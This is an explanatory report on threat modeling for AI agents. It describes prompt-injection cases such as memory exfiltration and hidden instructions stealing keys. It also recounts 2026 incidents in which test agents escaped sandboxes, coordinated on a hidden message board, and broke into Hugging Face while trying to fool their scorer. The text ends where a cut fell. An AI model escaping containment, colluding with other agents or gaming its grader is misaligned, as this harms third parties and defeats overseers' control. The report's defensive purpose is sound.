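# Choosing and validating threat models for layered security in autonomous AI agents

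## What a threat model is and why layered security depends on it

A threat model is a written statement of what a system protects, from whom, what its designers assume the attacker can do, and what they trust. Engineers write one before they choose safeguards because a safeguard's usefulness depends on the attacker. For example, a door lock keeps out a passer-by but not a former tenant who kept a key.

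An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a shell (a program that runs typed commands), email or a database. Companies usually put several controls around an agent, such as permissions, isolation from other systems, filters, human approval and monitoring. Each control is a layer, meant to stop, detect or limit attacks that the others miss.

Suppose a company gives an agent the job of paying its suppliers. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, looks up each supplier in a database and prepares a bank transfer. The company's money and supplier records are assets, meaning things worth protecting. An adversary is anyone who might try to steal, alter or block an asset, in this case a fraudster outside the company. His capabilities are what he can do. He can send the agent any email he likes, but he cannot log in to the company's bank.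 A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. One trust boundary is where the fraudster's email enters the text that the agent works from, and another is where the agent's request reaches the payment software.

Prompt injection is the attack most specific to agents. The attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of its user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and two security groups, describes a real case. ChatGPT's Mac app had a "Memories" feature that stored a user's preferences. Instructions in an untrusted document or website could get into that store and make the app send all of the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. The feature relied on the false assumption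 that only the user could shape what the app remembered.

### The four parts and the four questions

A usable threat model names assets, adversaries, capabilities and trusted components. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on systems in which agents delegate work to other agents, lists these assets: company data, access to tools, cloud resources, outgoing channels through which data could leak, irreversible actions (transfers, deletions, account changes) and the audit trail. The audit trail is easy to forget, but without it nobody can work out afterwards who did what. The adversary can plant content in data that the agent reads and can take complete control of one party in the chain, whether a sub-agent, a tool server or the orchestrator that hands out the work. The adversary can also watch which actions succeed to find the limits, and can keep its influence throughout the task session.

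*Bounded Agents* assumes as its baseline that only one party is compromised at a time. Assuming this about the attacker also means trusting all the other parties. Whether that is reasonable depends on the system. For example, two sub-agents that run on the same model and read the same documents may well be compromised together.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses a different trust boundary. It treats the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the security policy and a "reference monitor" as trusted. The reference monitor permits or rejects each action according to the policy. The AI model is outside the trust boundary, and security must not depend on its good behavior alone.

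Many teams build a threat model by answering four questions from Adam Shostack, a consultant who led the design of a version of Microsoft's threat modeling tool. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains the reasoning behind each. "What are we working on?" is meant to give the team a shared picture of the system, which can start as a whiteboard sketch. "What can go wrong?" deliberately avoids the word "threat" so that people outside security can answer without arguing over terms. "What are we going to do about it?" leaves room for accepting a risk, transferring it to someone else or dropping a feature, while "how do we fix it?" would not.

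The last question is "Did we do a good job?" It began as a mechanical check (is there a diagram, did we find some threats) and grew to cover whether the team fixed the problems it found and thought the exercise worthwhile. This is the hardest of the four questions to answer honestly, because a team can say yes after a good meeting and still be wrong about the attacker. Shostack also suggests revisiting the answer over time, for instance by checking whether penetration tests and incident reports reveal fewer or milder problems.

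### Defense in depth and the shared assumption

Defense in depth is the practice of stacking layers so that no single failure leads to harm. The phrase comes from military strategy, where defenders give up ground to slow an attacker down. In computing, the idea is that an attacker has to get past every layer, so a miss by one matters less. If three layers each miss one attack in ten, one attack in a thousand gets past all three, but that figure depends on their misses being independent of one another.

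Suppose the company with the payment agent adds three layers. The payment software refuses any transfer to an account number that doesn't match the supplier's record. A clerk compares each payment with the record before approving it. Overnight, a monitoring program flags any payment to an account not in the records. A fraudster appears to have to get past all three.

But the agent also has permission to keep the supplier records up to date, and the fraudster writes to announce a change of bank details. Once the agent has made the change, the software and the clerk both find a match, and the monitoring program reports nothing. Each layer works as its designers intended, but the designers all assumed that the record held the supplier's true account number, so one false entry defeats every layer. A phone call to the number on the original contract would probably catch the fraud, because it does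 not depend on the record.

The three layers were a rule in code, a person, and a program that looked back over the day. Their variety did not help because they all relied on the same evidence. This tendency of several layers to miss the same attacks is called correlated failure. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends diversity in its 2022 guide *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems*, partly because it helps to avoid "common mode failures", in which one cause brings down several parts at once. In the same guide, NIST warns that diversity may cost more than it is worth, and says that designers should trust any element only within limits. In the payment example, the supplier record passed its limit when the agent received permission to edit it, and nobody had documented this.

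### How the practice developed

The oldest rule in the field is to assume that the adversary knows how the system works. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher should remain secure even if it fell into enemy hands, as long as the key stayed secret. Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". The rule has carried over to AI agents. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), a study of open-source agents, assumes an attacker who knows the agent's source code, its default settings and the names of its tools.

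A century after Kerckhoffs, Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, specified exactly what an attacker can do. They were studying protocols that use public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message for a given person and only that person can unlock it. Informal arguments that such protocols were safe kept turning out to be wrong. Their attacker can obtain any message on the network. He is also a legitimate user who can start a conversation with anyone and get others to start conversations with him. Dolev and Yao also assumed that the encryption is unbreakable, that nobody can tamper with the directory of public keys, and that only the owner of each private key knows it.

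Because they had fixed the saboteur's powers, Dolev and Yao could prove whether a protocol was secure against him. In their first example, one user sends another an encrypted secret with her name unencrypted beside it, and the receiver confirms by returning the secret encrypted for the person named on the message. A saboteur who substitutes his own name gets the secret back in a form he can decrypt. Moving the sender's name inside the encrypted text fixes this, and they prove the fixed version secure against anything their saboteur can do. They then give an early and clear example of an added layer weakening a system. Adding another layer of encryption around the secret makes the protocol breakable again, because the saboteur can start new conversations in which an honest user removes the layers for him.

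A proof of this kind holds only as long as its assumptions do. Ten years later, *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) described how the designers of British cash machines had prepared for the wrong threats. Bank customers had been complaining of "phantom withdrawals", cash machine debits they said they had not made, and in 1992 hundreds of them went to court. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, was an expert for the plaintiffs, and he drew on interviews with former bank employees and criminals, victims' statements and the literature. He reported that the designers had prepared for criminals with the skills of a government signals agency, but most of the fraud came from implementation errors, bad management and insiders.

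Anderson's cases are mundane. A clerk issued an extra card on the account of a woman in Hastings and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank omitted any item shown on a cash machine statement from the statement it mailed to the customer, so he could keep the withdrawals off hers. When she complained, the bank did not believe her, and the theft came to light only because the clerk confessed. Another bank had kept theft down by requiring two people to handle unissued cards and PINs together. A manager abolished the procedure to save money, and losses rose tenfold. Anderson also lists many technical weaknesses in the encryption equipment, the kind the industry worried about most, but only two of those cases had led to losses, and he thought both could just as well count as implementation failures. Elsewhere, staff kept secret keys in open correspondence files, so Dolev and Yao's assumption about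 private keys failed without any code-breaking.

The banks misread evidence that might have shown them their mistake. They believed a computer security problem would scatter false withdrawals at random across the country, so when the disputed withdrawals clustered near customers' homes, they blamed careless customers. But thefts by a staff member at the local branch would produce the same pattern.

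Anderson traces the error to the banks' hiring of cryptographers from the government sector, who brought a military model that put secrecy first. The banks therefore built everything around keeping the PIN secret, and designers concentrated on what could possibly happen instead of what was likely to. His evidence is a set of cases gathered for one side of a lawsuit, and nobody could make a proper count because the banks kept no central record of complaints. The tenfold rise, though, is about as close to an experiment as a case study gets. Designing for likely attacks also requires caution, because they change. Anderson reports that in many countries organized crime ignored cash machines for years and then began targeting them, with dramatic effect.

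Two tools from 1999 gave designers a way to look for such mistakes beforehand. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) draws the attacker's goal as the root of a tree and the ways of reaching it as branches. Some branches are alternatives, so the attacker can choose the cheapest. Others are steps that must all be completed, so their costs add up. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way into a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If better pay raises the bribe to $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can use threats instead. Security layers are meant to be steps whose costs add up. But if they all depend on the same false assumption, an attacker may have a cheap alternative that bypasses every layer, and the tree includes it only if somebody thinks to draw it. Schneier recommends using the tree to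 list a system's security assumptions, such as that nobody could bribe its programmers.

The other tool was STRIDE, a checklist in a Microsoft memo. In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) sort threats into spoofing (posing as another user), tampering with data, repudiation (acting without leaving proof), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They also distinguish three terms that people often confuse. A threat is anything that could have an undesirable effect on the system, a vulnerability is the weakness that makes it possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit that weakness. The memo ran in an internal journal and, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, was not public for more than a decade. With some adaptation, the checklist is still a reasonable first pass at identifying threats to an agent.

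### What changes with agents

All of these methods were developed for software that does what its code specifies. The biggest difference with an agent is that it may treat anything it reads as an instruction. Older systems largely solved a similar problem. Databases can keep commands separate from the data that users type in, and processors can mark regions of memory as data that must never run. But a language model receives trusted instructions and untrusted content as a single stream of text. Developers have tried marking the untrusted parts, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites repeated cases in which persistent attackers got around the marking. It conjectures that they always will, at least where the defense lies in the model. This is unproven, but *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* reaches a similar view from the amount of work on such attacks, and concludes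 that protections have to hold even after an attacker has compromised the model. Dolev and Yao could start by assuming unbreakable encryption, but an agent's designer can't assume anything as reliable inside the model and has to find it in the surrounding software.

Agents also choose their own steps. The maker of a phone app knows roughly what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's user describes a task in ordinary language, often loosely, and the agent works out the rest as it goes, so nobody can list all the legitimate actions in advance. The agent therefore needs broad permissions to do its job, and an attacker who hijacks it gains them too.

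An attacker who hijacks an agent also gains its authority. Agents hold credentials, such as passwords, access keys and logged-in sessions, and *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey, stresses that a model's decisions can exercise that authority directly through its tools. In one case from *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, instructions hidden in a code file led the coding agent Claude Code to read a developer's secret keys and send them out. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one such command. An agent in this position resembles Anderson's bank clerk more than his code-breaker, because its access is legitimate and misuse of that access looks much like normal use.

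An agent may also run for hours, in a loop where its goals, plans, memory and actions feed one another, and take a great many actions between human checks, whereas a person usually reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) for this reason treats an attacker's persistence as a separate dimension, ranging from a single interaction to a campaign over many sessions. A sentence in an email that the agent reads in its first minute can shape a payment it makes hours later, and the clerk who approves the payment sees the amount and account number but probably never sees the email.

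## Recognizing a threat model that is comfortable but wrong

A comfortable threat model is one that a team keeps because it suits its existing tools, budget or schedule, not because evidence supports it. The British banks that Anderson studied had one and kept it by blaming their customers for the disputed withdrawals. The company with the payment agent would have one if somebody there suspected that the supplier records could be wrong, but nobody wanted to slow payments with phone calls.

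A comfortable threat model may contain the same false assumption as an honest mistake. When contrary evidence arrives, a team that made an honest mistake changes its model, while a comfortable team looks for another explanation. A reviewer therefore needs to know what evidence the team has seen since it wrote the model and how it responded. Few organizations publish that kind of record, but OpenAI did after its own models broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

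### What OpenAI had prepared for

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent has to break into a program and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI left out the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never intended to release.

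The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct connection to the internet. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service that fetched it from the internet for them.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it designed these controls to address the risks that agents would make unauthorized outside connections or contact prohibited destinations, and that staff would be unable to tell which model had done what on the network. OpenAI adds that the controls balanced security against usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time.

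All of these risks involve an agent making a connection that it shouldn't. They don't include an agent attacking the package service or a group of agents helping one another. The first omission is surprising because OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test whether its models could break into software, in an environment that was secure only if they could not break into the package service. A high score would have been evidence that the isolation was weak.

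### How the assumptions failed

On July 8 agents reached the internet through the package service. They then found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had left exposed online. Between July 11 and July 13 the agents used those credentials, together with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems, to run commands on 41 of the workers that process its datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling a single worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

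The fullest account of the agents' behavior is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board inside the package service. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

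METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's first statement had described the attack as a search for the test's solutions, but within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. A designer who had tried to list what an agent might be after would probably have thought of the answer key and protected that.

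OpenAI has not listed its assumptions, but its account of the environment and of its staff's decisions implies at least four. The middle column gives an inferred reason why each was convenient.

| Assumption | Why it was convenient | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Each run works alone. | Staff could assess the risk of one agent at a time. | About 1,200 agents shared discoveries, and later agents built on the work of earlier ones. |
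| A shared internal service is not an attack path. | One package service, with one shared credential, could supply many runs. | Agents used the service to exchange messages and to reach the internet. |
| An agent with an impossible task stops. | Nobody had to confirm that every task had a solution. | Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved. |
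| Alerts during a security test are expected noise. | Tests could carry on without interruption. | Staff traced an alert to the test on June 27 and let the test continue. |

The first two assumptions failed together because two seemingly separate layers, keeping the agents apart and keeping them off the internet, both relied on the package service. On July 9, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked an agent that had broken out of its sandbox, but the agent then got around them through the same service. The message board also made each weakness more serious, because hundreds of agents could use whatever one of them found.

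OpenAI had some evidence beforehand that some tasks might be impossible. ExploitGym's creators had warned of this, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, though some of those may just be very hard. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually ones with an impossible task. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents reason, the more likely they were to join the message board.

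In an earlier example from training, on May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from online files that it could not open. It tried to break into the package service instead of reporting the problem. When OpenAI reviewed its training records after the later incident, it found that this kind of probing had become more common over one of the research model's training runs, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. The company had been teaching the model to do what its threat model assumed an agent would not do, and it could have learned this earlier from its own records.

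### The warnings, and the restart on July 7

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet, which they should not have been able to do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the trouble in July did not know about the board or understand its importance.

On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious probing inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to get further into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, although agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before.

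Heavy agent activity then brought the package service down late on July 4. An alert followed on July 5, and this time responders found the administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the service. They also reported the weakness to the software's vendor. The response was competent. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

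The repair held for less than two days. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on July 6, but one succeeded just after midnight Universal Time on July 8, and by that afternoon agents had a new message board. The responders had treated the July 5 break-in as a problem with one service and one known route, so closing the route seemed sufficient. In late May, however, agents had been seen cooperating and continuing to look for a way out. A threat model based on that behavior would have given the responders reason to expect another attempt.

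Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. Apparently nobody at OpenAI had yet considered that OpenAI might be the source. On July 19 OpenAI began investigating after an alert about unusual activity in its own network, and on July 20 its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that some of these credentials matched ones its intruder had taken.

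By then, nine days had passed since the first break-in at Hugging Face and almost eight weeks since the late-May sighting. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI had programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It says the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI is saying so in hindsight, and the June 27 alert did reach a person.

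### The lessons OpenAI drew

OpenAI's main lesson for threat models is that organizations should stop assuming a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, proceeds one step at a time, or is limited by how much a person can attend to at once. Agents can continue from one task to the next, share what they find, and combine weaknesses into a route that nobody would notice by assessing each weakness separately. OpenAI expects outside attackers to use groups of agents this way soon, so it addresses this advice to companies in general.

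The company also concludes that every security goal needs several independent controls, and that nobody should treat any one of them as fully reliable. It has removed the package service from its research sandboxes and is adding separate network controls at the sandbox and in the wider infrastructure. It warns that a guarantee may not last, because production systems change quickly and small, unrelated changes can combine to open a gap.

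This is good advice, but most of it is about the attacker's strength, and the staff who handled the June 27 alert already knew that agents were sharing messages and moving through the network. OpenAI addresses that problem under incident response, where it promises clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

### A new adversary, poor isolation or poor governance

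In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident". Some outsiders agreed, including Platformer, whose *A big week for AI denialism* described it as the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system planning and carrying out such an attack. On this view, the threat model failed because a new class of adversary had appeared.

METR's findings are the best support for it. The agents divided up the work, and one of them sent out hundreds of assignments. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the rest, and together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. The evidence for how the agents behaved is strong, even though METR worked from data that OpenAI supplied, OpenAI could redact non-public information, and AI agents did much of the reading. METR took no payment apart from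 free use of OpenAI's models, and it says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it.

Other security specialists saw an ordinary failure of isolation. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* called it a "classic containment failure" and noted that exposed credentials and unpatched weaknesses are familiar to any defender. It also warned that such disclosures also serve as advertising for a company's models. Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, likewise thought the story was more about containment than the attacker. Their case is strong in one respect, since the agents would probably never have reached Hugging Face, however many of them there were, if the package service had offered no path to the internet.

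However, SANS was writing while OpenAI was still investigating, and it discussed the attacker as a single agent. Later information about the message board makes the incident look less ordinary, as does the failure of the July repair, a type of fix that usually works against a familiar attacker.

Another explanation is that OpenAI governed its tests badly. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* argues that removing the models' usual safeguards may have been necessary, but that OpenAI should then have relied more on other controls, such as strict network isolation, separate credentials, live monitoring and automatic shutdown. Recorded Future sells security services and has an interest in this conclusion, but Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack is good evidence for it. The reconstruction covers roughly 17,600 agent actions, most of them on paths that failed,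 and that much activity gives a defender many chances to notice an intruder.

OpenAI's timeline supports the governance explanation even more strongly. Staff saw the message board in late May and again on June 27, but the tests continued. METR's investigation cannot show how well OpenAI responded, because the agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's investigation process.

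These explanations mostly cover different parts of what happened. Poor isolation gave the agents a route, and their numbers and persistence explain why closing it once was not enough. Governance explains the six weeks between the first sighting and July 8. Those six weeks matter most for judging a threat model, because no team can foresee every attack but any team can act on what its own staff have seen. OpenAI's assumptions look like an honest mistake before late May, but that is much harder to say after June 27. It is less clear that OpenAI kept those assumptions because they were comfortable. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its practices shaped the response, and a tired person on call can make the same decision as one protecting a schedule. But the assumptions were convenient, since the stricter controls OpenAI imposed in July slowed its research.

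### Other disclosures in summer 2026

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in 141,006 test runs, the company found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. The tests took place in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company had checked. The models therefore didn't have to break out of the test environments. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions either.

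Anthropic wrote in July that "we need to change how we model such threats". At first it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training, because the models had repeatedly described the systems they attacked as part of a simulation. A later assessment by Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, and withdrew much of that explanation. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had kept concluding that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When researchers replayed the run with clearer evidence, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said.

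In early August Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another organization's system after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. Irregular attributed this to the same misconfiguration that had affected Anthropic, according to Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*. Two competing labs had relied on the same supplier for isolation, and a single error broke it for both. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable when the stakes are this high and asked for federal standards on testing and containment.

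A milder case involved Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The firm Frontier Security reported that the model had reached the internet from a test environment, downloaded the answer key from a public site and read the solution. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) notes that the model did not hack anyone. Here too, an agent used a path that its testers had presumably thought was closed.

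An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is a useful comparison with June 27. UK AISI reports that on July 28 its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project, and they stopped all related tests. As at OpenAI, the alert came during a security test, when odd behavior is easy to excuse. But it came a week after OpenAI's disclosure, which must have made the staff more willing to believe the alert.

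### Warning signs for a reviewer

A reviewer can look for the following signs in the threat model, the test results and the log of past alerts.

- Untested trust: The model relies on a component, a supplier or a setting, and nobody can say when anyone last tried to break it. Irregular's environments had no internet access according to the instructions given to the models, and everyone took that as a fact. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape first, under close supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution.
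- Threats excluded for convenience: The reviewer should ask why each excluded threat is out of scope. "It would slow us down" can be an acceptable answer if someone with authority has accepted the risk in writing, but often the model gives no reason at all. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. As Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits, the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. A test range full of fictional companies had seemed low-risk because nothing in it was real, but the agent inside it could do real damage.
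- Tests that only confirm: A test says little if it looks for trouble only where the threat model expects it. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the agents escaped. Anthropic's first search covered only the runs that it believed could have reached the internet, and the fourth incident was among the runs it had left out. The reviewer should ask what result would have counted against the assumption, and whether any test has ever produced one. OpenAI now plans to have AI agents attack its research environments continuously.
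- Alerts explained away: The reviewer should read the alerts that staff closed without action and check what evidence they had for closing them. On June 27 the explanation was correct, since the activity did come from the test, but that did not make it harmless. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use. OpenAI has since reversed the burden of proof for its most severe alerts. Responders who cannot show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false are expected to pause the activity.

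## Mapping what the agent can reach and whom it trusts

A map of everything an agent can reach gives a team a chance to notice a component like OpenAI's package service before anything goes wrong. To make one, the team works in this order:

1. List the assets.
2. List every tool, credential, memory store and shared service.
3. List every source of text that the agent reads.
4. Draw the data flows.
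5. Mark the trust boundaries.
6. Write the assumption list.

The lists come before the drawing because a team that starts with a diagram will probably draw the system it meant to build.

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support agent. The agent reads incoming email, looks up orders in a database, issues refunds of up to $200 and writes back to the customer. An employee decides on larger refunds. The agent also keeps notes on each customer for the next conversation.

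### Listing what the agent can touch and read

The shop's obvious assets are its money and its customers' records. It should also list the refund log and its email address, which a fraudster could use to write to customers in the shop's name. Putting a figure on each possible loss helps. The $200 limit applies to a single refund, so an agent that answers 500 emails a day could pay out $100,000 daily if nothing limits the total.

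The list of tools and credentials should come from the live settings, because design documents go out of date. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take there. The shop's agent needs one customer's orders at a time, but its database password may give it access to every customer's. In an August 2026 blog post, NIST described many of these problems as the same ones that "have plagued identity management systems for decades", so an ordinary access review should find many of them.

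Memory stores are easier to overlook. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes an attack called MINJA that used only ordinary queries to plant entries in agents' memories and succeeded 98.2% of the time. Planting an entry doesn't complete an attack, but the shop's agent would later read the false entry as its own note. Shared services belong on the list too. If the agent and the accounts department use the same login at the payment company, a problem with either affects both.

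The next step is to list the sources of text that the agent reads. Customers' emails and attachments are the obvious ones, but the order database also contains text that customers typed, such as delivery instructions and gift messages. The agent also reads tool descriptions to decide which tool to use, and whoever runs a tool writes its description. In the conference talk *Every Component Passed Review*, independent security architect Schneider warns that a description can change after a team has approved it. The remaining sources are help pages, error messages and the agent's old notes.

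A little hostile text can be effective even among a large amount of harmless text. Schneider cites PoisonedRAG, a 2025 study in which attacks on a basic document search succeeded more than 90% of the time with just five planted documents among millions. Better search systems weaken the effect but do not remove it.

### Flows, boundaries and assumptions

The data-flow diagram needs an arrow for every route that text or commands take. An email enters the model's context. The model queries the database, and an order record comes back into the same context. The model then requests a refund, writes a reply and saves a note. Another arrow runs from that note to the model in a later conversation, and a team that traces only one conversation will miss it.

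Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, divides an agent into five zones: inputs, planning, tools, memory, and messages between agents. Every hand-off between zones is a trust boundary, and Schneider regards a diagram that shows none of them as merely an optimistic component diagram. At each boundary, the team asks who could have written the data that crosses it and what checks that data. The delivery instructions cross a boundary when the agent reads them, even though they come from the shop's own database. The refund request crosses another on its way to the payment software, which receives an amount and an order number but no reason for the refund.

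Wherever the answer is "we trust it", the team has found an assumption. A short list for the support agent might look like this:

| No. | Assumption | Evidence | Owner | Sign that it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person writing is the customer who placed the order. | The sender's address matches the order; nobody has tried a forged one. | Head of support | Customers report replies or refunds they never asked for. |
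| 2 | Refunds go only to the card that paid. | Payments staff tested the setting last month. | Payments engineer | Any refund reaches another account. |
| 3 | The agent reads only the orders of the customer it is answering. | None. | Database administrator | The query log shows lookups of other customers. |
| 4 | Text in the order database contains no instructions from outsiders. | None. | Database administrator | A delivery note addresses the agent. |
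| 5 | Small refunds cannot add up to a serious loss. | Last year's totals, from before the agent. | Finance manager | The daily total doubles. |
| 6 | Replies are the only way text leaves the shop. | Engineers reviewed the network settings at launch. | Platform engineer | The agent's software contacts an unlisted address. |

The shop can't rely on number 4 at all, since any customer can type anything into the delivery box. Number 5 looks better supported than it is, because last year's refunds all went through employees, who would have become suspicious of a customer making a tenth claim. The owner is whoever has to act when the sign appears, so it is better to name a person than a department.

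### Two quick tests for dangerous combinations

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns against giving an agent all three of the following: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out. Text written by an attacker can tell such an agent to fetch the data and send it to the attacker. Checking for this combination takes a few minutes once the lists exist. The support agent has all three. The shop could remove the third by limiting replies to fixed templates, sent only to the address on the order.

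Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea. It recommends that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. "Changing state" means altering something outside the agent, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. An agent that needs all three properties should have human supervision.

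With fixed templates, the support agent would pass Willison's test but still fail Meta's, because a refund changes state. This is the main practical difference between the tests, since Willison's covers stolen data but not the money the shop could lose through refunds.

Meta's rule is too permissive in one respect. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can post in a company's name can do damage without access to private data, yet the diagram accompanying the rule, as reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labels every pair of properties "Safe".

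Both tests also depend on where the team sets the boundaries of a session or an agent. The support agent might save a false note in one conversation and pay a refund because of it in another. A team that trusts the agent's own notes would see nothing wrong with the second conversation. The same problem arises when work is split between agents. Schneider describes a customer-service system in which one agent talks to customers and another moves money. The agent that moves money never reads customers' messages directly, but it acts on what the other agent passes along.

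Neither test measures the size of the harm, so a $20 refund counts the same as an emptied database. The tests also don't cover plain lying, such as a customer falsely claiming that a parcel never arrived, which requires no hidden instructions. Failing either test is therefore a strong reason to redesign the agent, but passing both is only weak evidence that it is safe.

### STRIDE on the support agent

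STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist from 1999, still finds a good deal when a team applies it to the example:

| Threat | In the support agent |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone forges a customer's address and asks about that customer's order. |
| Tampering | An outsider gets false information into the customer notes. |
| Repudiation | The agent and the accounts department share a login, so nobody can prove who issued a refund. |
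| Information disclosure | The agent includes one customer's address in a reply to another. |
| Denial of service | A flood of emails uses up the agent's budget, and real customers wait. |
| Elevation of privilege | An email leads the agent to look up orders that its sender has no right to see. |

All six are worth fixing, and finding them takes little knowledge of AI. Attacks are harder to find when they consist of several steps that are each permitted. Suppose a customer writes several times over a month. One email leads the agent to note that the shop has agreed to waive the return requirement for this account. When later emails ask for refunds of about $150, the agent reads its note and pays them, so the customer keeps both the goods and the money.

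A reviewer who checks each component separately may find nothing wrong. The emails come from the real account holder, the agent has permission to write notes, every refund is under the limit and goes to the right card, and the log is complete. The false note counts as tampering under STRIDE, but a reviewer of the notes store would normally check whether an unauthorized program can write to it, and here the note was written by the agent, which is authorized.

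Schneider identifies three things that STRIDE doesn't naturally model: an attacker's meaning that persists from one step to the next, causes that run across components, and harmful combinations of legitimate functions. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) adds that STRIDE leaves out poisoned training data and doesn't explicitly consider interactions between agents. These criticisms are fair, but the first three have more to do with how teams use the checklist than with its six headings. Schneider concedes that an attack can look compliant when each component is reviewed separately, but not when the reviewer applies STRIDE to the whole path.

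The team picks an entry point from its list of text sources and traces one specific attack scenario across the diagram. At each boundary, it asks what could go wrong, what would prevent it, and what would happen if that prevention failed. The team then develops the worst scenarios into attack trees. For the shop, tracing the false note would lead directly to assumption 5.

### EchoLeak, where the parts looked sound

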